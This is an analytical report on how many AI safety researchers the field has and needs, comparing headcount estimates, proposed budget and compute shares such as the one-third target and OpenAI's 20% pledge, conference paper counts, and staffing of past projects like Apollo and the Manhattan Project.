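# How many safety researchers the AI transition requires: the forecasts and how they are made

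## What "enough researchers" means, and how many there are now

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the field prepares for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems become able to do most of the intellectual work that people now do. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that there is a decent chance such systems will arrive within the next decade.

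There is no accepted answer to how many people should work on safety before then. The field is young and small. It grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in recruiting and training people for the field.

Funders ask the question because they have to decide whether more money would buy more useful work. The 2026 paper *How much technical talent is there?* starts from the premise that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for safety work, and tests whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers whom funders could direct to that work. Training programmes ask because they must choose how many people to admit and for which jobs. They face a labour market in which, according to 80,000 Hours, some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants but are still hard to fill because few applicants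 have the required skills. Governments ask because several have set up bodies to test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and each of these bodies needs a staff budget.

### Four meanings of "need"

People who say that AI safety needs more researchers can mean quite different things. The simplest is that employers have funded vacancies they want to fill. Job boards make these easy to count, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that examined job postings at leading AI companies, warns that postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 openings could be large already or brand new. Vacancy counts also leave out worthwhile research that nobody has funded.

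A regulator or auditor is more likely to use "enough" to mean the staff needed for specified tasks. The planner lists the tasks, estimates the labour each one takes and adds up the estimates. The total depends heavily on the list, and an agency can complete every task on it without solving the underlying safety problem.

Researchers with a deadline in mind often want a different figure, the number of people needed for a chosen chance of solving the problem by that date. Working it out requires guessing how much total work the problem will take, forecasting when the solution must be ready, and deciding what risk of failure to accept.

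An economist might also define "enough" as the number beyond which another person is not worth the cost. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the field at about 400 people. A reader asked how many there should be, saying he could not tell whether 80,000 Hours, Hilton's employer, would like the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. He suspected that each extra person adds a little less than the one before, with no obvious point at which to stop.

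The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 20 people specialise in testing AI models for one dangerous skill. Every number in the table is invented. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year.

| Meaning of "need" | Assumptions | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Funded vacancies | Employers have money for 10 more posts | 30 |
| Staff for specified tasks | A law requires tests of 15 models a year, at 4 researcher-years each | 60 |
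| Chosen chance of success by a date | A reliable test takes at most 500 researcher-years to develop with 50% probability, and at most 2,000 with 90% probability; the deadline is 5 years away | 100 for a 50% chance, 400 for a 90% chance |
| Last person worth the cost | A post costs $200,000 a year; the nth person adds $40 million divided by n | 200 |

Two people could quote 30 and 400 here and agree on every fact. The figures also respond to different events. A new grant raises the number of vacancies but doesn't change the legal workload. If the deadline is shortened to two and a half years, the staff needed for a 50% chance doubles to 200, while the other rows stay the same. That estimate also assumes, optimistically, that effort simply adds up, so that 400 people finish in 5 years what would take 100 people 20, though research can seldom be divided so neatly.

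### What counts as safety work

Any headcount also depends on whose work qualifies. Technical safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. It includes alignment, the attempt to give a system the goals its developers intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. In evaluation, both developers and outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour. Governance work is research, policy and regulatory work on how people develop, deploy and supervise AI. Capabilities research is work mainly intended to make AI systems able to do more.

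People in the field draw the lines between these definitions in different places. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* includes rigorous tests in its description of technical safety research, which makes evaluation part of it. The same guide recommends jobs that combine technical and policy work, such as designing technical policy solutions inside government, and anyone counting the two groups separately has to split these people between them or guess where they belong. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers, had one "Technical" category for model training, evaluation, alignment and interpretability, and another for policy, law and economics. Respondents who train larger models and those who look for signs of deception in them would therefore both tick "Technical".

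The border with capabilities research is even harder to draw, because the same work can serve both safety and capabilities. 80,000 Hours counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, among the techniques for understanding and controlling AI. The technique also made chatbots far more useful as products. Labour statistics do not resolve the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI development jobs as specialised roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, and includes the people who train and fine-tune them. This definition covers an engineer who fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for help with weapons as well as one who fine-tunes it to write better code, so a count of capabilities staff based on it would include some safety staff.

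Most headcounts of the safety field leave out AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination. Hilton, for example, counted only the time people spend on risks of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and excluded work that bears on those risks indirectly. Someone who regards discrimination by present-day systems as a safety problem would get a larger total from the same list of institutions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety and ethics and found two largely separate literatures. Mainstream venues published 97.1% of the safety papers, and only 63 safety papers appeared at the three venues devoted to ethics.

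### McAleese's counts

The most detailed headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who published one in 2022 and another in September 2025. He reports full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time, or several people working part-time whose hours add up to one full-time job.

For the 2022 count, McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI. His preferred source was an organisation's staff page, followed by people who worked there, the names on safety publications and, as a last resort, LinkedIn. He gave each organisation a central estimate and lower and upper bounds. The technical total was 277 people (range 99 to 558) and the non-technical total was 86 (range 41 to 203). He rounded these to 300 and 100, which gives the figure of 400. The 277 included 80 people without a listed organisation, mostly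 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes whom he had found through their posts on a research forum.

The 2025 count uses much the same method on a longer list. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he made what he calls an intuitive guess based on its team page, LinkedIn and what it had produced. The technical list has 70 organisations and 620 active FTEs, and the non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. He rounds these to 600 and 500, or about 1,100 in all. A second posted version of the analysis gives 604 active technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones. The technical totals differ by under 3%, which is trivial beside the other uncertainties.

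His technical total includes 100 FTEs that he labels as evaluation, about a sixth of the technical field. These are the staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, and the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. He counts another 25 people at the institute under governance.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year, which would double the field in a little over three and a half years. This growth rate is less reliable than the headcount because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new company. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 estimated that it had at most 30 people, compared with about 50 on McAleese's curve, and McAleese agreed that his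 figure was too high. Overestimating the early numbers makes growth look slower than it was. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing, and found growth of 28% a year.

Comparing the two headcounts directly, without the curve, gives annual growth of 26% on the technical side (from 300 to 600 in three years) and 71% on the non-technical side (from 100 to 500). But McAleese's two lists cover different sets of organisations. The later list includes a combined 48 FTEs at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which all study or campaign on AI policy. All three existed well before 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. Some of the apparent growth in governance work therefore comes from a broader search. Some is certainly real, since the European AI Office, which has 50 FTEs on the later list, dates from 2024.

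### What the counts miss

Several people who work at organisations in the 2025 count commented on it and corrected their own entries. The broadest objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations, who are only some of the people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research full time in departments that do not advertise it, and he thought that Chinese groups in particular were missing. He would have counted 18 technical FTEs at his own centre, instead of the 10 listed. He accepted that some listed staff do other work, but expected the omissions to outweigh that.

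McAleese agreed with the main point. He gave the example of a language model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and whom his total would not include. He said he might add a category for such people. The 2022 count had a rough version of this category, the 80 people without a listed organisation, but the 2025 count has no equivalent.

Other corrections would lower the count. The list has 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would reduce the figure to about six. He expected the same of other institutes with a broad remit. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each institute's staff worked on safety, and may have guessed too high.

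The laboratory counts are the weakest part of the technical list. McAleese has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers found these numbers surprisingly small, and one put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese said he had worked from published research agendas and counted only teams that do safety research full time, and he conceded that his counts could be too low because the companies were growing so fast. Using a wider definition, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which Anthropic called too low, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

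One reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's past revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the technical field of 2016 at under 50 people, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to over 100. The reader suggested that each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, so the current list must be missing people too. The reader thought the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure of 600 technical FTEs, or 900 to 1,200.

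The 2022 count did miss organisations that already existed. The Stanford Center for AI Safety and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, had no entries that year, but the 2025 list dates their founding to 2018 and 2021 and counts 38 FTEs between them. However, McAleese pointed out in reply that he had also changed his assumption about how organisations grow, which raises the estimate for every early year even if no missed organisations are found. The revision for 2016 mixes the two effects, so a correction calibrated on it is probably too large. An undercount in the technical figure still seems likely, given the missing academics and the small laboratory teams. The non-technical figure has errors in both directions, and it is hard to say which are larger.

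### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours published Hilton's estimate on its website in December 2022, and he described the method in a forum post the following month. He estimated 400 people (90% interval: 200 to 1,000), the same number as McAleese. About three quarters of them did technical work. He excluded people still training for the field and engineers who build systems that safety researchers happen to use.

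The agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, because McAleese's count was one of Hilton's three inputs. The other two were AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and an adapted version of Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic computer science.

| Hilton's method | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
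|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's approach, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adjusted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton combined the three values by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. An unusually high value raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average. Applying this method to the means in the table gives about 312 technical and 107 governance FTEs, or roughly 420 in total.

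The middle row bears on the complaint about academics because it comes from the only method that tried to include university research at large. Its technical figure is more than twice McAleese's. Its interval is also the widest of the three, because the relevant share of academic computer science is poorly known.

Support staff were harder to count than researchers. Hilton defined them as people in complementary roles, who help with the direct work but don't do it themselves. For each organisation in AI Watch with enough data, he calculated the ratio of researchers to total staff, then applied the average ratio to the whole field. The ratios varied so much that his 90% interval for the number of support staff ran from 2 to 2,357, with a mean of 770. That range is too wide to plan with, which matters because a programme to double the number of researchers would also have to hire the people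 who manage and pay them.

Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought that more time would not have helped. An earlier version, which took three or four hours, gave 300. He wanted to show that few people work on the problem, and he rightly considered the two results equivalent for that purpose. Someone who wants to know how many more people to train needs a more accurate starting figure, because an error of a few hundred is as large as a whole year's recruitment.

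### Signs of growth in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. 80,000 Hours now thinks 1,100 may be an undercount, because the figure covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but does not break this estimate down by organisation or type of work, so it is difficult to check against McAleese's.

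Publ­ication counts suggest that much of the recent growth has happened outside the organisations he lists. *Whose Safety?* found 580 safety papers in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers at the venues it covered. A separate classification, restricted to three large machine-learning conferences, found 744 for 2025, or 6.1%. Because the shares are close, the difference in totals probably reflects the number of venues more than different definitions of safety. In the second dataset, only 150 of 954 safety papers from the first two conferences of 2026 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Paper counts are a poor measure of the number of researchers, since one researcher may write several papers and many people contribute to a safety paper only once. But a count that starts from a list of safety organisations will miss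 most of the people who wrote the other 804 papers.

Training programmes are growing too. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which recruit and support people for the field, that about 2,000 research fellows and some 300 fellows in other roles will pass through safety programmes in 2026. The research fellows alone outnumber everyone in McAleese's 2025 count, but they add much less research time than 2,000 full-time researchers would. If each fellowship lasts three months, which is an assumption, they total 500 researcher-years, and Hilton's rule would exclude all of that time because the fellows are still learning the work. How much they add to the field depends on how many find jobs in it afterwards.

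## Setting the target as a share of capabilities work

The AI safety field, with about 1,100 people, is much smaller than the AI industry, and many public calls for more safety work start from that contrast. A planner can turn it into a target by choosing a comparison group, such as the staff of the leading AI companies, deciding what share of it ought to work on safety, and multiplying the two. With a group of 10,000 people and a share of 20%, the target is 2,000. Dividing the current number of safety staff by the size of the same group gives the safety ratio, which can be compared with the chosen share to see how far the field is from the target. The same method works for money, research papers or compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

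This method doesn't require an estimate of how hard the safety problem is or when a solution must be ready. The target depends entirely on which capabilities workers are counted and what share of them is used, and the people who have proposed targets have chosen different groups and shares.

### Why safety should keep pace

The usual argument for this kind of target is that safety work has to keep up with what developers build. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with 23 co-authors, makes the argument most fully. The paper notes that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and that technology companies had enough cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. Developers can make systems more capable by spending this money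 on bigger models, but the paper argues that the main safety problems can't be solved that way and need dedicated research and engineering. If that is right, a boom in AI investment will widen the gap between capabilities and safety unless somebody deliberately sets part of the money aside for safety work.

They add that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, so the funding should come before dangerous systems are built. They also think extra research has a fair chance of helping, because people have done comparatively little work on many of these problems. At the time, an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

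These are reasons to raise the share, but they don't establish how large it should be. The paper gives no calculation to support a third rather than a quarter or a half, and it acknowledges that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

### One-third and one-to-one

Bengio and Hinton's paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The version released in October 2023, which VentureBeat reported a week before the first international AI safety summit, already included this figure. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author, called one-third the minimum in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the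 West Propose Joint Strategy*, asks leading developers for the same minimum and asks governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Hinton later applied the fraction to computing power, telling CBS News that companies should devote "like a third" of theirs to safety research.

The one-to-one ratio is harder to trace. *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Hinton came close to this in a tweet of 5 May 2023, writing that AI development should continue but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (quoted in Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). That July, Bengio asked a US Senate subcommittee for investment on the scale of the space programme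 or nuclear technology, but gave no ratio to capabilities work (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

The two targets may be closer than they sound. Bengio and colleagues describe their target for safety, a third of a company's R&D budget, as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That can be true only if a good part of the budget goes to something else, such as fitting existing models into products, and in that case a third is already close to one-to-one. If all R&D counts as either safety or capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities, and one-to-one would require half the budget.

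The one-third target also uses a broad definition of safety. Its list of research areas includes robustness, bias reduction and defences against misuse. A company could therefore count work that most headcounts of the safety field exclude.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

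The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received around 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

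OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise, which it now describes as covering safety work across the company. The original announcement presented the compute and the new team as parts of one effort.

The wording was vague enough to allow such disagreements. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The promise also applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

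Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes the promise, and its supply doubles annually. If a team gets 20 units every year, its share falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If it gets 5 units a year, its share falls from 5% to about 0.6% over the same period. The company could say in both cases that it had kept its promise.

### The present share of staff

In early 2026 the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson asked the main AI laboratories how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so she had Glass.ai count them from public information. According to Mint's republication of her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

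Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, including security and the protection of users' mental health. It counted staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might be working on safety, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which companies reward people who report flaws. These choices raise the count, but a search of public pages will miss employees who say little about their work online.

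OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none supplied a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work. xAI did not reply.

The share also depends on who is counted. The 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and all other employees, so 3.4% is the safety share of the companies' entire staff. If half of the employees worked in R&D, which is only an assumption, the same 373 people would make up 6.8% of that half. A narrower definition of safety staff lowers the share. McAleese counted just 85 FTEs at three of the four companies.

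### The present share of papers

Publications are easier to count because conferences list every paper they accept. *Whose Safety?* covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning based on their titles and abstracts. In a second round, the model dropped papers that mentioned safety only as a side issue.

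Safety papers made up 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The separate classification of papers from three large machine-learning conferences, which also used a language model, covers 2019 to 2026 and produced similar results.

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) | Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
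| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | not covered | 999 (8.3%), from two of the three conferences |

The estimate of 1 to 3% that Bengio and Hinton's paper quoted in 2024 is therefore out of date, at least for these conferences. The trend is more certain than the exact level. *Whose Safety?* repeated its second round with another language model, and the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, since most papers passed. The first round used a looser rule and let through 3,172 safety papers over the six years, compared with 2,182 after the second. Keeping the looser rule would have raised the total by 45%.

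The papers' topics also affect the comparison with the one-third target. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 concern interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 deal with control, deceptive behaviour, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though dangers of this kind feature heavily in the public case for safety research. The share is much higher if ethics papers are included. The same study found 1,213 of these in 2025, and safety and ethics papers together number 2,495, or 12.4% of the total. That is probably the fairer comparison for a target that covers ethical use, though it still leaves out the robustness work that the study filed under reliability.

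Dedicated safety organisations account for a shrinking share of this output. In the three-conference data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Over the whole period, about 600 of some 2,300 had such a link. These are minimum figures, because the search used a fixed list of names and checked only the front page and acknowledgements of each paper.

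The share of papers that are about safety is a poor measure of the balance between safety and capabilities work at the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies seldom publish details of how they develop their models, so much of their capabilities work isn't counted. The share is probably a better measure of the balance at universities.

### Older headcount comparisons

Before such counts existed, people in the field relied on round numbers. A familiar comparison was 100 safety researchers to 100,000 people working to make AI more capable, or one to a thousand. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton gave no figures but advised young researchers to compare the number of people improving AI with the number trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could make the most difference.

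The old count of safety researchers is out of date. McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would be 0.6% of 100,000, six times the old ratio. But the 100,000 figure was never firm either. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States alone had AI development jobs in March 2026. Against that total, 600 researchers are 0.12%, which is near the old ratio of one to a thousand even though the safety field has grown sixfold.

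This last comparison sets a worldwide count of safety researchers against a workforce in one country. That workforce includes AI developers at every kind of employer, such as an engineer who installs a fraud detector at a bank. Few of them can be helping to build the most advanced models, since the four laboratories in Olson's column employ about 11,000 people in total.

### What the shares mean in people

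Applying each share to each group gives very different targets. The group sizes below come from the sources above, and the targets are calculated from them. The 20% column uses the figure from OpenAI's pledge, which was for compute, not staff.

| Comparison group | Size | 20% | One-third | One-half (one-to-one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of four AI laboratories | 11,000 | 2,200 | 3,700 | 5,500 |
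| Capabilities workers in the old comparison | 100,000 | 20,000 | 33,000 | 50,000 |
| AI development workers in the United States | 519,000 | 104,000 | 173,000 | 260,000 |

In the first row, the target is one-third of 11,000, or about 3,700 safety staff, which is ten times the 373 people Glass.ai found. To reach it without growing, the four companies would have to move about 3,300 of their current employees into safety. If they hired new people instead, the target would rise as the total workforce grew. With the 10,627 other employees still in their posts, the companies would need about 5,300 safety staff to reach one-third, which means about 4,900 new hires.

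Bengio and Hinton's paper sets its target as a share of the budget, so neither number is the one it calls for. AI companies spend heavily on compute as well as salaries, and safety teams may divide their money between the two differently from other teams. Imagine a company with an R&D budget of $9 billion and 3,000 research staff, each of whom costs $1 million a year, so that salaries take $3 billion and compute $6 billion. It gives safety $3 billion, or one-third of the budget, which meets the target. If a tenth of that pays for people and the rest for compute, the company has 300 safety researchers, or 10% of its research staff. If half of it pays for people, the company has 1,500, or 50%. OpenAI's pledge, if kept in full, would have been an extreme case, with a team of about 25 people using a fifth of the compute the company had secured.

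### How the ratio changes over time

The safety field can grow and still shrink relative to capabilities work. In McAleese's fitted curve, the number of technical safety researchers rises by 21% a year. One commenter's rough guess is that capabilities work grows by 30 to 40% a year. At the midpoint of 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities work is multiplied each year by 1.21 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.90, so it falls by about 10% a year and halves in a little over six years.

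The four laboratories now have about 3.5 safety staff for every 100 other employees. If these rates applied to them, in five years they would have about 970 safety staff, 2.6 times as many as today. But the number of other employees would grow to nearly 48,000, so the ratio would fall to 2 per 100. For safety staff to make up a third of the total by then, they would have to grow in number by about 130% a year.

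Small changes to the assumptions alter the result. If capabilities staff grew by only 30% a year, the ratio would fall by 7% a year, and at 40% it would fall by 14%. The 21% growth figure for safety staff is probably too low, for the reason given earlier. McAleese's two totals for the whole field imply growth of 40% a year, which would make the ratio rise slowly, though part of that growth reflects his wider search.

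The paper counts show a much clearer increase. In *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers grew by an average of 107% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 24% for all accepted papers. This must be partly because so many of the new authors work outside safety organisations. The ratio may well be falling inside the AI companies while it rises at academic conferences. Nobody has published the several consecutive years of staff figures that would settle this.

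### Problems with the yardstick

Companies can meet a ratio by reclassifying existing staff, without changing the research they do. A developer that has to show 3,700 safety staff could count its security engineers, its content moderators and the people who train its chatbot to be polite. This would be hard to challenge because some of them do work that matters for safety. Tech Brew quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company will run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That category is loose enough that it could include a large share of a company's staff.

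Anthropic claims the opposite problem, that real safety work goes uncounted. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time making a product safer, they contribute 100 FTEs of safety work, but a tally of full-time safety staff would include none of them. A headcount ratio would also reward a company for moving these people from product teams to a separate department, even if they were more useful where they were. Anthropic's claim is difficult to check because the company has not said how much time its staff spend on such work.

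Some work, such as training on human feedback, also serves both safety and capabilities, and *Whose Safety?* counts 398 papers on alignment training as safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a statement quoted by Kahn that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. In a company that works this way, an accountant could count much of the budget as either safety or capabilities. People trained as safety researchers can also end up on capabilities teams.

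The most serious difficulty with a ratio, even if everyone agreed on the labels, is that it measures need only if the safety task grows in proportion to the capabilities workforce. There is no evidence that it does. Suppose three companies each hire 1,000 people to build similar models. The one-third rule requires three times as many safety staff as it would for one company, but a reliable method for detecting deception, once published, could serve all three. Every new model does need its own tests, but the amount of testing depends on how many models the companies release and how dangerous they might be, neither of which staff numbers measure.

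The rule can even lower the safety target while capabilities research speeds up. If a company automated half of its capabilities research and dismissed the people who used to do it, its safety target would fall by half, even though its models might be improving faster than ever. Bengio and colleagues emphasise that AI already helps to automate programming and chip design, and they say progress depends heavily on money, chips and algorithms. Headcount doesn't measure most of that, which may be one reason they set their target in terms of budgets.

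### The case for a crude ratio

People who defend ratios can accept most of this and reply that outsiders can check a ratio, whereas whether a company has done "enough" is a matter of opinion. Glass.ai estimated the safety share without the companies' help, and another firm could repeat the estimate next year using the same rules. Relabelling is less of a problem if the person counting sets the definition and keeps it fixed. Hadfield said that AI laboratories need to "walk the walk" on safety, and a published ratio gives the public some way of telling whether they do.

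The reply works better for staff and papers than for the targets people have proposed, which concern budgets and compute that outsiders cannot see. When CBS News asked the laboratories how much of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number, and the public learned only from leaks inside OpenAI that the Superalignment team was not getting its share. Outsiders could check the one-third target only if a company published its safety spending, its total R&D spending and its definition of safety.

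Even a rough staff count can show whether a company is close to such a target. If Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff at the four laboratories, the true number would be about 1,100, or 10% of all employees. Correcting for that would address much of the companies' complaint about the estimate, but the total would still be less than a third of the 3,700 that the one-third rule gives.

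## Estimating the need from past projects

Another way to estimate the number of researchers needed is to look at how many people it took to solve large technical problems in the past. In this method, called reference-class estimation, forecasters start with the typical size of finished projects that resemble the new one, then adjust for the ways in which the new one differs. Transport planners predict the cost of a railway this way, using records of many earlier railways. Nobody has yet made an AI system far more intelligent than humans, let alone a safe one, so planners for AI safety have to use projects from other fields, and their estimate depends on which projects they consider similar.

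### McAleese's list

McAleese tried the method in the discussion below *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the post that contains his latest headcount. He began with two extremes: the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 FTEs, and the law of universal gravitation, with one (Newton). He then listed four efforts that he thought more comparable to AI safety, since they were technical, fairly recent and aimed at a specific challenge:

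- Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, with about 2,000 researchers and another 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics
- the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres
- ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists among 5,000 FTEs
- CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and its Large Hadron Collider, with about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators around the world

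He concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on major technical problems, which is a weaker claim than saying they can solve them. It still implies a much larger field, since 3,000 technical researchers would be five times his count of 600. At the 21% annual growth of his fitted curve, the field would take more than eight years to reach 3,000.

McAleese also said that ChatGPT had produced the project figures using web search. Chatbots can confuse employees with collaborators, or peak headcount with the total over many years, so the figures need checking against better records.

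### Checking the Apollo figure

The figure of 400,000 is about right for NASA as a whole, but probably too high for Apollo. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, which reproduces a NASA history, says contractors had 376,700 people on the programme in 1965. NASA's historical data book (NASA, 2023) lists 34,049 agency employees in June of that year, which brings the total to about 411,000. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a similar peak of 433,000 (390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centres and 10,000 in universities), but describes it as NASA's entire workforce.

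NASA was also launching weather satellites and planetary probes and doing aeronautical research. About half of its budget went directly to human spaceflight, mostly to Apollo, and the centres under its Office of Manned Space Flight employed 14,596 people, 43% of the agency's staff. If contractors divided their people in about the same way, Apollo had closer to 200,000 workers. The line between Apollo and NASA's other work is unclear because NASA's administrator, James Webb, deliberately stretched the definition of Apollo to cover projects such as the robotic Moon probes.

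Far fewer of these people were researchers. NASA classed 13,265 of its own employees, or 39%, as scientists and engineers. The share among contractors, who did most of the manufacturing, was probably lower. If it was between 10% and 39%, NASA and its contractors together had 51,000 to 160,000 scientists and engineers across all programmes. Most were probably engineers who designed and tested hardware.

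McAleese gave no other source for the remaining figures, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude. Some are also ambiguous. CERN's employees are mostly engineers, technicians and administrators, while most of the physicists who use its machines work for universities elsewhere, and "3,000 researchers on site" may mix the two groups. The genome figure could mean 3,000 people working at one time or 3,000 in total over 13 years, and the second would be a much smaller effort.

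### The Manhattan Project

McAleese's list omits the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though people often invoke it when they call for an emergency programme on AI safety. Historians usually put its peak workforce at about 129,000, in June 1944. About 84,500 of them were construction workers, and 40,500 operated the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, chiefly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Those two groups made up 97% of the total, so the 129,000 figure greatly overstates the size of the scientific effort. The scientists at Los Alamos and at university laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley and New York probably numbered several thousand.

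The table adds the Manhattan Project to McAleese's list. An asterisk marks the chatbot's figures.

| Project | Peak staff | Researchers among them | Duration | Was the science known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | About 411,000 for all of NASA; perhaps 200,000 for Apollo | 13,265 scientists and engineers at NASA; contractors unknown | 1961–1972; first landing after 8 years | Largely |
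| Manhattan Project | About 129,000 | Several thousand (rough) | 1942–1945 | Partly: physicists had discovered fission, but nobody had built a reactor |
| Human Genome Project | Unclear | 3,000* | 1990–2003 | Yes, but sequencing was slow and expensive |
| CERN and its collider | Unclear | 3,000 on site, 15,000 collaborators* | 1994 to the present | Yes for the machine, which was built to look for new physics |
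| ITER | 5,000* | 2,000 engineers and scientists* | 2006 to the present, unfinished | Largely |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 5,000* | 2,000* | Under a year | Largely: scientists had worked on the technique for decades |

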